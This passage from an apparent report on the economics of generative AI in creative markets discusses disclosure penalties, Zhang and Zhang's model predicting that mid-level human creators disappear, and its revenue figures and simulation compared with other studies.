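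The audience's penalty is easier to measure on platforms that treat labelled work the same as other work. YouTube says that disclosure doesn't limit a video's reach or its eligibility to earn money, and Spotify says that it doesn't rank music lower for responsible disclosure, according to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026). If both statements are accurate, any loss the label causes on these platforms must start with the audience.

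### Will mid-level creators disappear?

The total income of human creators can hide large differences between them. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) predicts that AI will mostly eliminate human work of middling quality. In the paper's model, creators differ in skill and buyers differ in how much they will pay for quality. AI work is very cheap to make, but the model caps its quality at 65% of the human level. The least skilled creators leave, the middle group switches to AI, and only the most skilled still work without it. Someone who could make work slightly better than AI's would earn too little extra to justify the effort.

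The large amount of AI work also makes all work, human or AI, harder to find, which lowers the value of every purchase. If this effect is large enough, cheaper AI can leave society worse off overall.

Zhang and Zhang calculate how prices and sales would change after AI arrives:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Price of human work | 2.32 | 2.00 |
| Price of AI work | – | 1.10 |
| Potential buyers who choose human work | 14.4% | 12.8% |
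| Potential buyers who choose AI work | – | 35.4% |

Multiplying price by the number of buyers shows that human creators' total revenue falls by about 23%. Total spending nearly doubles, because most buyers of AI work bought nothing before. This result is more optimistic than the appeal model's, in which every dollar spent on AI books comes from other books. The figures may be unreliable, though, because Zhang and Zhang report that the average price falls by 72%, while the prices and shares in the table imply a fall of only about 42%.

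Zhang and Zhang also simulate the change over time with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. The number of active human creators falls almost to zero, then recovers to about nine, or 18% of the original number. The survivors have become more creative and less focused on technical skill. But Zhang and Zhang chose settings under which some human creators would survive, so the 18% is not a forecast. They also assumed that AI improves much more slowly at creative work than at technical work, which helps explain why creativity helps creators survive in the simulation.

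Their model has no disclosure penalty, so it doesn't directly show what would happen if the stigma ended. One way to add the penalty is to treat it as a reduction in AI's quality. A 40% penalty would lower the limit from 65% of the human level to 39%, and removing it would reverse that. Creators of middling skill, who had been safe only because buyers marked down AI work, would then be at risk. The most skilled would be less affected.

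McGurk and Khachaturov also predict a shrinking middle, with most of the value going to the owners of AI systems and a smaller share to verified human work. Their prediction is about who captures the value rather than how many people have jobs, so mid-level writers could keep working for less pay. Zhang and Zhang's prediction is easier to refute because they expect the work itself to disappear.

Evidence from Amazon doesn't support this prediction so far, since Reimers and Waldfogel found no gap among middle earners by 2025. A gap could still appear later, because the simulation's periods don't correspond to months or years. A stronger test would follow the same authors' royalties over several years and check whether middle earners stop publishing more often than top earners.
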